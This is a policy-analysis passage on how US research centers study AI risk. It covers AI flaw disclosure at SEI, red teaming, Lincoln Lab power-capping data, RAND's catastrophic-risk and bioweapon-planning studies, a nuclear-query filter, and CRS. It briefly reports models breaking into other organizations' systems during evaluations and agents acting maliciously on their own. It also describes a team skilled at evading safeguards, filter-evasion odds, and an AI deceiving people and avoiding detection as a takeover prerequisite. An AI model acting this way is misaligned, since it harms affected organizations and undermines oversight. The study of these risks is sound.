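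CNA (2022) found many opportunities for AI to reduce harm, including some that used existing techniques. The incidents it studied are good evidence of where things go wrong, but they can't show how often AI would have helped. AI could make each strike safer while allowing many more strikes. If it halved the harm per strike but tripled the number of strikes, total harm would rise by 50%.

CNA's study came out in February 2022. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had ordered the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in January, so the study's release did not prompt it. He approved the plan on August 25, committing the Pentagon to do more to prevent civilian harm and to respond better when it occurred (Grynkewich, Burks and colleagues, 2024).

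The case is stronger that CNA's earlier research influenced the plan. In the CNA podcast *Civilian Harm Mitigation is a Moral Imperative and a Strategic Priority*, Lewis and two colleagues discuss the decades of work that made the plan possible. They know the subject well, but they are also describing the impact of their own field.

The plan's influence on CNA's research is easier to show. The plan called for the Pentagon to be ready to limit civilian harm in any kind of operation, so a Pentagon policy office asked CNA to study large wars. *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues, 2024) was the result. In February 2025, CNA ran a wargame on the same subject, set in the Indo-Pacific, with 25 participants. According to CNA's *Research Highlights October 2025* (2025), the lessons included setting up dedicated teams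 to assess harm to civilians.

Two years after the plan, *AI and SE Enabling CHMR* (Mahanty, 2024), a presentation from the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, called for considering civilian harm when designing, training and testing AI systems. This is the closest match to CNA's advice on AI itself, but it was a recommendation in a talk, and it is not clear that the Pentagon changed any AI system because of it.

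## AI engineering and security at the Software Engineering Institute and Lincoln Laboratory

Laboratory FFRDCs influence policy mainly through methods and tools that officials later build on, and less through written advice. An agency that needs a rule on reporting AI flaws, for example, will probably start from a reporting system that already works. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon runs such a system for ordinary software. Since 1988 its CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which Carnegie Mellon University describes as the world's first computer security incident response team, has collected reports of software flaws and helped to get them corrected. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) describes the practice. Coordinated disclosure means telling the affected companies about a flaw privately, so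 that they can prepare a fix before attackers hear of it.

The SEI is now trying to extend this system to AI. NIST's *AI Incident Management*, a set of workshop slides on planned federal guidance, lists Carnegie Mellon's incident documentation among existing resources, alongside MITRE's ATLAS, but this is still far from adoption in a rule.

### From a report to a fix

The SEI launched its AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) in August 2023 and had it fully running that October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. The team focuses on AI that defense and national security organizations use or care about. It handles ordinary software bugs in AI systems and attacks that exploit how a model learns.

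Reports can now reach the team through FLARE-AI, an open-source website that SEI staff helped to develop with universities, nonprofits and AI companies. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes the route:

1. Anyone who finds a flaw fills in a form, and the site turns the answers into a report in a standard format.
2. That person chooses who receives it. The options include the SEI, government agencies, incident databases and the companies that develop or host models.
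3. Reports for the SEI arrive in VINCE, the system CERT/CC already uses for software flaws, where specialists from CERT/CC and AISIRT review them.
4. If a report warrants it, the SEI arranges disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that have built the same model into their products.
5. The SEI can then give the flaw a number in the public list of software vulnerabilities and publish a note to warn users.

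The vendor still has to make the fix, and the SEI can't order it to.

*Lack of Sufficient Guardrails Lead to Excessive Agency (LLM08)* (2025), a note from the CERT Coordination Center, describes a flaw in a Retell AI service that creates human-sounding telephone agents using OpenAI's models. According to the note, the agents can do too much with too few restrictions, so a criminal could use them for phishing or other deception on a large scale. Unlike a product with a normal bug, the service arguably worked as designed, and the flaw was in how much its makers let it do.

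It is hard to tell how much work the team does. The magazine's account of the team's first six months lists lessons but doesn't give the number of cases, and neither does the university's account of FLARE-AI. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT, thinks many AI flaws have probably gone unreported.

The reporting forms may be partly to blame. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, while MITRE's had 53. CERT/CC's form required 13 answers and was one of three that allowed anonymous reports. However, AI researchers often didn't know that coordinators like CERT/CC existed. FLARE-AI's own form requires six answers and asks for more only when they are relevant.

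Longpre and colleagues, who include two SEI staff, also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. The consultation is decent evidence about what discourages people from reporting, but only case counts could show whether easier reporting leads to more repairs.

### Why a model is hard to patch

A programmer can often fix a bug in ordinary software by correcting a few lines of code and sending out an update, but an AI model has no equivalent lines. Its behavior comes from a huge set of numbers produced by training, and its developers often can't tell why it made a particular mistake. If the mistake disappears after retraining, they may have removed its cause or only fixed the example they tested.

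*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), which has three authors from the SEI, gives the example of subtly altered images that fool image classifiers. Researchers have studied these images for over a decade and made little progress against them. Flaws in models that anyone can download are even harder to fix, because a company can't recall the copies.

Ordinary computing has a few problems like this too. Sinha and colleagues mention Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, and the protocol that directs internet traffic, which is insecure but too entrenched to replace. The industry blocks the specific attacks it knows about, makes new ones harder to carry out and adds other layers of protection. Sinha and colleagues want AI developers to do the same and to design systems that stay safe when the model fails. They also recommend recording each kind of attack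 as a class and each working version as a separate flaw, which would keep a company from assuming that blocking one jailbreak prevents the others.

Coordination matters more when fixes are slow. Researchers once found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which fixed the weakness. Google later released models with the same weakness. A coordinator who had contacted both companies might have prevented that.

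*Mind the Gap* (2024) is more pessimistic about borrowing from cybersecurity. It argues that AI differs enough to need new approaches, partly because companies want to protect their data and models, and partly because someone has to take responsibility for each flaw. It proposes that an independent third party oversee reporting. CERT/CC already does something similar, though a company outside the United States might not regard a Pentagon-sponsored center as independent.

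The SEI's process probably works well for AI up to the last step. The SEI can find the affected companies and warn them, but a warning is less useful when nobody knows how to fix the problem.

### Measuring trust in autonomous weapons

The SEI and the Pentagon's research office set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) in 2023. An operator's trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* reported after the launch that there were no established standards for testing or measuring calibrated trust.

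Average scores can hide a mismatch between an operator's trust and a system's accuracy. Suppose a system identifies vehicles correctly 95% of the time by day and 65% at night, and its operator accepts 80% of its answers in both conditions. If day and night missions are equally common, the operator's trust matches the system's average accuracy, but it is too low by day and dangerously high at night. Detecting this would require separate test results for each condition as well as a trust questionnaire such as IDA's TOAST.

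In April 2025 the center published a guidebook on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning. *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026) describes the guidebook as emphasizing the system's trustworthiness and the operator's trust in it. Program managers can ignore the guidebook's recommendations unless the Pentagon makes them requirements.

### Testing models on hacking

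Exam scores are a poor guide to whether a language model can do a cybersecurity job. An early study found that GPT-3.5 Turbo did very well on a common exam for penetration testers, who break into systems with the owners' permission. But Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and OpenAI Recommend Ways to Evaluate Large Language Models for Cybersecurity* points out that an exam mostly tests recall. A break-in requires the tester to choose a sequence of steps and recover when one fails.

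Three SEI researchers and two from OpenAI wrote the paper behind that article, *Considerations for Evaluating Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Tasks*. It contains 14 recommendations, according to OODA Loop's *Two Emergent and Sophisticated Approaches to LLM Implementation in Cybersecurity*. For example, evaluators should test several current models before drawing conclusions about models in general, and should say whether they are measuring capability or risk. A test can show that a model can write a working attack, but estimating the risk also requires knowing who might use the model, against whom, and what those users could already do without it.

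This is good advice, though it also suits OpenAI, which would prefer that people not treat a high hacking score as proof that its model is dangerous. Other parts of the paper suit OpenAI less, because they explain why the exam results it advertises for its models mean little.

The SEI's work on red teaming has a broader evidence base. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams, which test conventional computer systems. All the AI papers described a team exploiting an AI component, while none of the cyber papers did. But none of the AI papers described agreeing on the rules of the test with the system's owner, scanning the rest of the system for weaknesses or breaking into its ordinary software.

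Real attackers use whatever method is easiest. A team that only typed prompts into a chatbot would never have found the missing permission check behind ShadowRay. Sinha and colleagues therefore want AI and cyber red teams to merge. AI red teams would specify which attacker they are imitating, agree on rules in advance and share their tools. Cyber red teams would add AI specialists and look for rare failures that a standard checklist would miss.

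But the figures describe published papers, and companies may do the missing steps without writing about them. The recommendation also favors the SEI, because some people on the other side of the debate want new disclosure centers just for AI, which would compete with CERT/CC. *AI Red Teaming*, by Spring and Bawa, explains that officials at the federal cybersecurity agency CISA also want AI red teaming to fit into existing software testing. But CISA's agreement isn't completely independent, because it belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, which pays for some of CERT/CC's work, according to a notice from the Software Engineering Institute (2025).

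In September 2025 Sinha and colleagues wrote that misaligned AI systems appeared to pose very little risk or had shown misalignment only in artificial scenarios. That judgment has held up poorly, because models broke into other organizations' systems during evaluations the following year. The paper did suggest thinking about such cases by comparing the model to an employee who turns against the company.

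### Lincoln Laboratory's energy experiment

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's best-documented public contribution to AI policy may be its measurements of electricity use. Its supercomputing center has tried several ways to reduce AI's energy use, including tools that stop unpromising training runs early. *New tools are available to help reduce the energy that AI models* (Foy, 2023) reports that one of the center's techniques can cut training energy by 80%. The laboratory's goal for its own data centers is a 20% reduction, according to its *Green Instrumentation and Experimentation*.

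The simplest technique is power capping, which limits how many watts a chip may draw. Samsi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *From Words to Watts*, tested it on LLaMA 65B, the largest version of a language model that Meta released in February 2023. They ran the model on four Nvidia A100 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, using 4,096 grade-school math problems in batches of 64. They repeated the run with each chip limited to 250, 175 and 150 watts, and with three maximum answer lengths. The table compares the lower limits with 250 watts. A token is a word or part of a word.

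| Maximum answer | Extra time at 175 W | Energy saved at 175 W | Extra time at 150 W | Energy saved at 150 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 6.2% | 21.8% | 15.3% | 32.8% |
| 512 tokens | 6.5% | 24.0% | 21.7% | 34.7% |
| 1,024 tokens | 7.4% | 23.9% | 21.7% | 34.6% |

A 175-watt cap was a good trade, using about 23% less energy for 7% more time. A 150-watt cap saved another 11 percentage points but nearly tripled the delay. Samsi and colleagues called the analysis preliminary and warned that a single cap might not suit every task. They measured only the GPUs' energy and did not simulate people sending requests at different times, as users of a real chatbot do.

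In a separate test on older chips, Samsi and colleagues found that the model used roughly three to four joules per token. A 1,000-token answer would therefore take about one watt-hour, enough to run a 10-watt light bulb for six minutes. Splitting the model across more chips raised the energy per token.

The Lincoln team later studied power capping across an entire supercomputer (Zhao, Samsi and colleagues, *Sustainable Supercomputing for AI*, 2024), but newer research shows that the team's 2023 result doesn't fully apply to newer systems. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) found that capping saves little while a model generates text for users who want quick replies. The chip spends much of that time waiting for data from memory, so it draws less power than the cap allows. Fixing the chip's clock at a lower speed worked better, saving up to 32% of the energy while reducing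 output by less than 1%.

The Lincoln figures fit this explanation. A job that uses 23% less energy over 7% more time draws about 28% less power on average, which is close to the 30% cut in the limit. The chips must have been running near the original 250-watt limit, so lowering it was bound to have an effect.

*Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) tested Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs with power limits from 300 to 600 watts. The GPUs drew about 420 watts when handling a single reasoning request, so the 500- and 600-watt limits had no effect. A 400-watt limit reduced power without slowing the model. At 300 watts, the model ran at less than a third of that speed, and the whole system used 2.5 times as much energy per token as at 400. But when the GPUs served four requests a second, 300 watts was the most efficient setting, by about 4%.

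A power cap can still work if operators tune it to the job. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) tested this on systems that use separate chips for reading prompts and generating answers. A tuned cap produced 18.8% more tokens per joule but 12% fewer per second. The best fixed clock speed produced 15.4% more tokens per joule and only 3% fewer per second, a tradeoff many operators would prefer.

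A regulator could easily have made a mistake by turning the 2023 result into a rule. Cutting the power limit by 30% saved nearly a quarter of the energy in Lincoln's experiment, but the same cut from 600 watts on the Blackwell chips would set the limit at 420 watts, about what they were already drawing. A rule about energy per token would work better when hardware changes than a rule about watts per chip.

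### Laboratories that build what they test

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) and Lincoln Laboratory both build and evaluate technology. In a job notice, *Senior Machine Learning Engineer*, the SEI says it creates and tests new technologies and moves them into practice for the Pentagon, other agencies and private industry. Lincoln prototypes military technology, and in 2019 MIT and the Air Force began a joint AI accelerator that includes Lincoln researchers.

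An FFRDC has no products to sell, but its engineers can still have conflicts of interest. If they helped an agency choose a model and later tested it, they would be judging their own decision. They might also hesitate to fail a program that their sponsor had spent years defending. GAO's 2019 review of conflict-of-interest rules covered the Pentagon's five study centers, so it is not evidence that either laboratory manages these conflicts well.

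It makes sense to involve the builders in early tests, because they know where the weak points are and the sponsor wants to find faults while they are cheap to fix, as MITRE did with its hospital robot. The incentives change once the sponsor has spent the money and wants to put the system into use, so someone else, such as the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, should run the final test. CaTE's methods could be very useful to that office, but CaTE is a partnership with the part of the Pentagon that develops new technology, so it shouldn't make the final judgment on whether a weapon is ready.

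Working with AI companies could also compromise the researchers' independence. The SEI wrote its evaluation advice with OpenAI, and a Google employee co-wrote the *FLARE-AI* paper. The researchers have still criticized companies. Longpre and colleagues reported that even experienced researchers struggled to work out where to send reports, and that OpenAI had overlapping channels for the same kind of flaw. These complaints are mild, though, and while the Retell AI note publicly faulted a product built on OpenAI's models, it blamed OpenAI's customer rather than OpenAI. A critical note about a partner's flagship model would be better evidence of independence.

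Outsiders can also repeat some of the laboratories' work. Lincoln used commercial chips and a model that other researchers could get, so other teams could run similar tests, and by 2026 they had found the limits of its advice on power capping. Nobody outside the government can do that for a classified weapon, so the choice of who tests it matters much more.

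## Catastrophic AI risk studied at RAND and the national laboratories

Researchers at RAND and the Energy Department's laboratories have studied whether AI could contribute to a disaster on the scale of a nuclear war or a severe pandemic. AI has never caused such a disaster, so they can't count past cases as CNA did with civilian casualties. RAND has instead reviewed other people's research, reasoned through scenarios and run an experiment. The laboratories can test AI models with questions about weapons whose details are secret by law.

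### What the law counts as a catastrophe

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. By these definitions, an AI system that permanently took control of the world but left people alive would be a catastrophe but not an existential one.

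The act required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of these risks and report to Congress within a year, then every 10 years. It listed pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and "emerging technologies", but did not name AI. The act became law about three weeks after ChatGPT's release. The second report isn't due until December 2033, a schedule far too slow for AI.

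### Six hazards compared

FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) assigned the assessment to the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, an FFRDC that RAND runs for DHS. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) reviewed unclassified research they found by searching academic databases. For each hazard, they asked how it could unfold, what harm it would do, what people could do about it and how good the evidence was. They counted damage to ecosystems, societies and human well-being as well as deaths, because an event could wreck governments everywhere while killing relatively few people.

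| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modeling |
| Asteroids and comets | One about 3 km wide every 10 million years or so | Geological record and astronomy |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
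| Pandemics | Natural ones will increase | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for engineered ones |
| Supervolcanoes | About once every 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions happen, but the record is incomplete |

Willis and colleagues chose not to rank the hazards by probability, and their own sources show why. The chance of a supereruption over 30 years, about 0.2%, is estimated from geology, but the 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 comes from a study they cite that surveyed the opinions of 80 people. Ranking the hazards by these figures would make AI seem 25 times more likely to cause a catastrophe, despite the difference in evidence. Many of the 80 also had a background in studying existential risk, and people who expect no catastrophe seldom take up that work.

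The assessment treats AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse. An attacker could use it to get information, or a system could pursue the wrong goal and cause unintended harm. Willis and colleagues thought, for example, that a machine launching missiles by itself was the least likely route to nuclear war. They worried more that a leader might wrongly believe an enemy attack was under way because of a faulty decision aid.

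They found no compelling evidence that AI could take over from humans in the next 30 years, and described such scenarios as thought exercises "rather than empirical and evidence-based concerns". This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the risk from AI is deeply uncertain, meaning that analysts don't know, or can't agree on, which model of the future to use or which probabilities to put into it. They also warned readers not to confuse low confidence with low probability. If the risk is that uncertain, a lack of evidence for a takeover is only weak evidence that one won't happen.

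The skepticism has held up only in part. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems can't make humanity lose control, which fits what RAND expected. But Axios also notes recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own. These incidents fall far short of a takeover, but they provide evidence on a subject that was previously only a thought exercise.

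The assessment's list of possible responses was bolder than its conclusions and included pausing AI development until safety protocols exist, which is unusual for a DHS-funded report. But Willis and colleagues wrote "not applicable" for AI under plans for response and recovery, because they couldn't tell what form a catastrophe would take.

RAND filled some of that gap the next year with *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which examined how to respond if human oversight failed to restrain a general-purpose AI system. The earlier "not applicable" was probably too pessimistic, because a government can decide who would be in charge of an emergency without knowing its exact cause.

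Willis and colleagues also recommended that the government pay for more research on catastrophic risks. That follows from the poor evidence they found, but RAND, like MITRE with its assurance labs, would be well placed to get some of the work.

### Could AI kill everyone?

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study by a team of three. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for one that would disprove this.

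RAND researchers examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate heating of the planet with greenhouse gases. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes their conclusions. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. They could not rule out extinction by pathogens, or say how likely it was. They considered mass production of extremely potent greenhouse gases a true extinction threat that might disprove the hypothesis, but it was unclear what AI would contribute.

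In any of these scenarios, an AI system would need four things:

- the goal of causing extinction
- access to machines and infrastructure in the physical world
- the ability to keep running without human maintenance
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection

The third is a severe obstacle for now. If a pandemic killed most of the people who run power stations and data centers, the AI system would probably shut down before it could hunt for survivors. The team acknowledged that an attacker could combine methods and that a much smaller population might not survive the next natural disaster.

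Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* disputes the approach. The observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risks, argues that an AI system in control of the world would not need an exotic weapon to cause extinction, because it could order some people to kill others, as governments have done in past genocides, and take as long as it liked.

RAND's team asked whether AI could physically kill everyone, while the observatory asks what would happen after AI had taken control. The observatory's argument holds if one accepts the takeover as a premise, which is the most disputed part. But it exposes a limit of RAND's approach, because showing that extinction is physically difficult doesn't show that losing control is unlikely.

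### The experiment on planning biological attacks

RAND's best evidence comes from a narrower study. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) tested whether the language models available in summer 2023 helped people plan a biological attack more than the internet already did.

The study's 45 participants, 27 from RAND and 18 from the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, played the attackers in 15 teams of three. The main comparison used 12 of the teams, three for each of four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, another had the internet and language model A, and the third had the internet and language model B. RAND did not identify the models.

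The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 to 9, discussed their disagreements and scored the plans again. Mouton and colleagues then combined the biology and security scores in a way that penalized plans weak on either.

| Access | Teams | Average score | Difference from internet only | p-value |
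|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 | – | – |
| Internet and model A | 4 | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and model B | 4 | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Either model | 8 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the models had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and none of these p-values was close to that. None of the plans was satisfactory.

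But twelve teams are too few to detect a modest effect. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% range from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. The study is good evidence that the models didn't turn poor plans into excellent ones, but they could still have helped somewhat.

It also tested the models with their safeguards on. Model A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the internet. Model B answered more readily, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. The results may therefore understate what the same models could do without safeguards.

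The three extra teams had unusual mixes of skills. Two had little experience with biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last even though they had a model to help. The third was expert at getting around safeguards and received the highest score, 5.24. However, fewer judges scored its plan, and they skipped the discussion that lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. Subtracting half a point would put it behind the best ordinary team, which scored 5.11. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the third team did well mainly by reading scientific papers carefully.

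They also pointed out that biological terrorism is rare, with 36 cases among 209,706 attacks in a database covering 50 years. They gave this share as 0.0001%, but it is about 0.017%. That is still tiny, though a record of attacks made without AI is limited evidence of what people will do with it.

Later work on stronger models is more worrying, though it doesn't all agree. In 2025 Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models released in 2024 could already guide people through difficult technical steps. They thought earlier assessments had relied too heavily on the idea that only hands-on experience can teach such skills. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training.

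However, a randomized trial in the summer of 2025 put 153 novices in a real laboratory and found no significant benefit from language models. About 5% of those with a model completed the whole series of tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, though the model users did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. Much of the disagreement probably arises because a model can give a correct answer that a beginner still can't carry out.

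The trial's models are already well behind those of December 2026, and the models in RAND's experiment are more than three years old, so the 2024 result is not evidence about current chatbots.

### Did the source of money make a difference?

Willis and colleagues state that DHS sponsored their assessment under a numbered task order. Mouton and colleagues say that "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations" paid for their experiment, but they name no donors. Income from operations is money that RAND earns, possibly including fees on government contracts, so donors may not have funded the whole experiment.

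It is less clear who paid for the extinction study. RAND describes much of the research at its Center on AI, Security, and Technology as independently initiated and supported by donors, but that doesn't establish who paid for this study. The firmest comparison is therefore between the assessment and the experiment.

The survey and the experiment asked different questions. Congress and DHS wanted a survey of six hazards, and RAND produced one without testing any models. The experiment had no government client, so RAND could choose one disputed claim and spend thousands of hours on it.

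Their conclusions were much closer. Both found little evidence that the AI of the time greatly increased the risk of catastrophe. The government-funded assessment was, if anything, more dismissive of an AI takeover, but only it listed a pause in AI development as an option.

The assessment also made the experimental team's research sound more worrying than it was. Its discussion of pandemics mentions that a chatbot had suggested a way to spread toxins and a possible cover story. It leaves out the more useful finding, which RAND had already published, that chatbots made no measurable difference to the teams' plans.

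This comparison can't prove much, because the two studies differ in subject and method and involve some of the same people. Willis and colleagues thank RAND's president, Jason Matheny, for his advice, and Mouton and colleagues thank him for emphasizing the importance of research on AI and biology. Emily Lathrop, who worked on the assessment's AI chapter, and Alvin Moon, who worked on its nuclear chapter, later co-wrote the extinction study. Similar conclusions could reflect shared colleagues as easily as independence from funders. A proper test would give the same question to several teams with different funders and also count the studies that nobody funded.

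Donors have kept funding RAND's work on advanced AI since the 2023 dispute over their influence. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* records a $6 million gift to be spent at Matheny's discretion, which he gave to the center whose director had overseen the biological research. The gift came after the experiment was published, so it can't have influenced the results, but it could have affected what the center studied next.

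RAND's later work has moved closer to the scenarios that the 2024 assessment called thought exercises. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports that 24 experts considered 11 kinds of legal and policy measures in early 2025 and were not very optimistic about most of them. RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* reports that the center published a paper in September 2026 on American strategy for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Donor money may have encouraged this shift, but rapid progress in AI would have been enough reason for it.

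### What the nuclear laboratories know

The Energy Department's laboratories can test whether an AI model's answers about nuclear weapon design are correct, which RAND's experiment couldn't do. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia employ people who already know the correct answers. An AI company can ask its model how to design a nuclear weapon, but its staff can't know whether the answer is right unless they have security clearances. The information they would need is secret by law, so the government can't simply give them a list of correct answers.

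The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the nuclear stockpile, oversees the laboratories' weapons work. In 2024 the NNSA began working with Anthropic to assess whether the company's Claude models could reveal dangerous nuclear information. That November, NIST's AI safety institute set up a task force on national security testing that included the Energy Department and 10 of its laboratories.

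In August 2025 Anthropic described a filter it had built with the NNSA and the laboratories. The filter is an AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless. The NNSA provided a list of warning signs that Anthropic could use without receiving the secrets behind them. Anthropic then wrote hundreds of artificial prompts to test the filter.

Anthropic reported that the filter was 96% accurate in preliminary tests. It caught 94.8% of the questions about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones, so it should usually not flag a student's questions about reactors or cancer treatment.

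These are good results, but the filter missed about one weapons question in 20. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 wordings would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one past it. They would also trigger the filter many times, so the filter is more useful if Anthropic investigates accounts that trigger it repeatedly instead of only blocking single messages.

Finding no false alarms also doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If a filter raised none in 100 harmless prompts, for instance, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Nearly all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless, so even a much lower rate could produce more false alarms than correct detections. When Anthropic tried the filter on real traffic, the filter flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East, and a second check cleared them.

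More fundamentally, the filter may not be protecting anything. A model trained only on public material may know nothing that would help a weapons program, and such a program would still need nuclear material and a great deal of engineering. But a capable model might piece together public facts that are dangerous in combination. The NNSA and the laboratories are best able to judge which is true, but they can't publish the evidence that would settle it.

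Anthropic said it would share its approach with other AI companies through an industry group. A company can run such a filter on its own service but can't make someone who has downloaded a model use one.

### Biology at Los Alamos

In July 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a study of whether OpenAI's GPT-4o could help people do biology in a laboratory. Trained scientists and novices would do ordinary tasks, such as growing and separating cells, as a stand-in for more dangerous work. GPT-4o could respond to images and speech, so a user could show it an experiment that was going wrong and ask for help.

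This was a sensible next step after RAND's experiment, which covered only planning, not the laboratory work an attacker would also have to do. But the announcement contained a plan rather than results, and GPT-4o is now obsolete, which is a problem for any slow study of a fast-changing product.

Los Alamos also has less of an advantage in biology than in nuclear weapons. Much of the relevant knowledge is public, and universities and companies have their own laboratories, as the trial with 153 novices showed. The government's special contribution is more likely to be classified knowledge of past weapons programs and current threats.

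### Who checks a secret result?

If Los Alamos announced that a model was safe based on a classified test, most outside scientists would be unable to check the claim, since even the number of questions might be secret. RAND also withheld some information about its experiment, including the names of the models and the details of the plans, but it published enough for readers to see how few teams there were.

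The laboratories also have interests of their own. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for several laboratories to use. That November, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up science by giving researchers AI tools built around the laboratories' computers and data. A laboratory that relies on a company's model has a reason to hope the model passes its tests, but also a reason to test it carefully, since the laboratory's own secrets could be at stake.

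GAO can check the work because it has staff with security clearances and can audit the Energy Department. It has also tested chatbots covertly. Congressional committees can ask for classified briefings, although few members could judge the quality of a set of test questions. The best reviewers are probably at another weapons laboratory. Los Alamos and Livermore already review each other's work on nuclear warheads, and they could do the same for tests of AI models.

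The laboratories could also publish more about their tests without helping anyone build a weapon. They could report the number of questions, the share the model got right, the version tested and whether its safeguards were on. Anthropic has published some of this for its filter, even though the knowledge behind the test is secret.

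## The Congressional Research Service: analysis without recommendations

CRS analysts read laws, court rulings, company statements and other people's research, then explain to Congress what these mean and what it could do about them, without recommending an option. Unlike RAND and the nuclear laboratories, they don't run experiments on AI models.

Congress set up CRS's forerunner in 1914, mainly to compile indexes and digests of laws. A 1946 law expanded that role, calling for "analysis, appraisal, and evaluation" of proposed legislation "without partisan bias" (quoted in Fisher 2019, testimony by a scholar who worked at CRS for decades). The current statute, reprinted by FindLaw, keeps the words about bias and requires CRS to hire people for their fitness for the job, regardless of their politics. This language doesn't rule out recommendations, and an "appraisal" of a bill could easily include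 one. CRS's refusal to make them seems to come from how it interprets its duty to serve both parties.

### From a question to a memo

Congress sends CRS roughly 75,000 requests a year, according to an Associated Press report cited in *President Fires Librarian of Congress Carla Hayden as White House Continues Purge* (Price, 2025). Any member or committee can submit one. For example, a member might want to know whether US law requires a person to approve each attack by an autonomous weapon. An aide sends CRS the question with a deadline, and an analyst who covers military technology takes it on.

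If the deadline is very short, the analyst may call the aide to find out what the member most urgently needs. CRS's director, Karen Donfried, described such calls at a June 2026 hearing, in remarks published in the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing*. An office that wants a fully cited memo by an impossible deadline might get a shorter answer, but Donfried promised it would still be accurate. With more time, the analyst could write the memo or brief the member in person.

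Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Judging by what CRS has published, a commander can satisfy that by deciding to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets. Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes to the policy but hasn't written the policy into law.

The memo is confidential unless the member releases it. Even then, CRS staff are not allowed to confirm that they wrote it. Under a 2015 policy described by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), an analyst asked about a leaked or published memo must write a new one that "neither confirms nor denies" that CRS wrote the first. FAS thought this took confidentiality too far. Confidentiality is still useful because it lets a Republican member ask privately whether a Republican president's order is legal.

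Unlike the memos, CRS's general reports usually name their authors.

### What CRS means by nonpartisan

CRS's analysis is nonpartisan in that it gives both parties the same facts and leaves the choice of policy to them. CRS still reports findings that help one side, and nonpartisanship does not require it to give each side equal space, since one side may have better evidence.

In its brief on the government's dispute with Anthropic, CRS tested one of the company's claims without taking a side. Anthropic said that the government's actions were harming it "irreparably". CRS compared the company's Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, with its annualized revenue of more than $47 billion, and wrote that the financial effect might not be significant.

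Gallo's May 2026 report on FFRDCs shows how CRS presents options without endorsing any of them. In the closing section, "Concluding Observations", which the 2021 version didn't have, Gallo writes that Congress "could" order the yearly performance reporting that GAO recommended or change the regulation for all FFRDCs. Congress "may" also consider requiring independent reviews of the centers' work. For aging laboratories, it could provide more money or tell agencies to send the research elsewhere.

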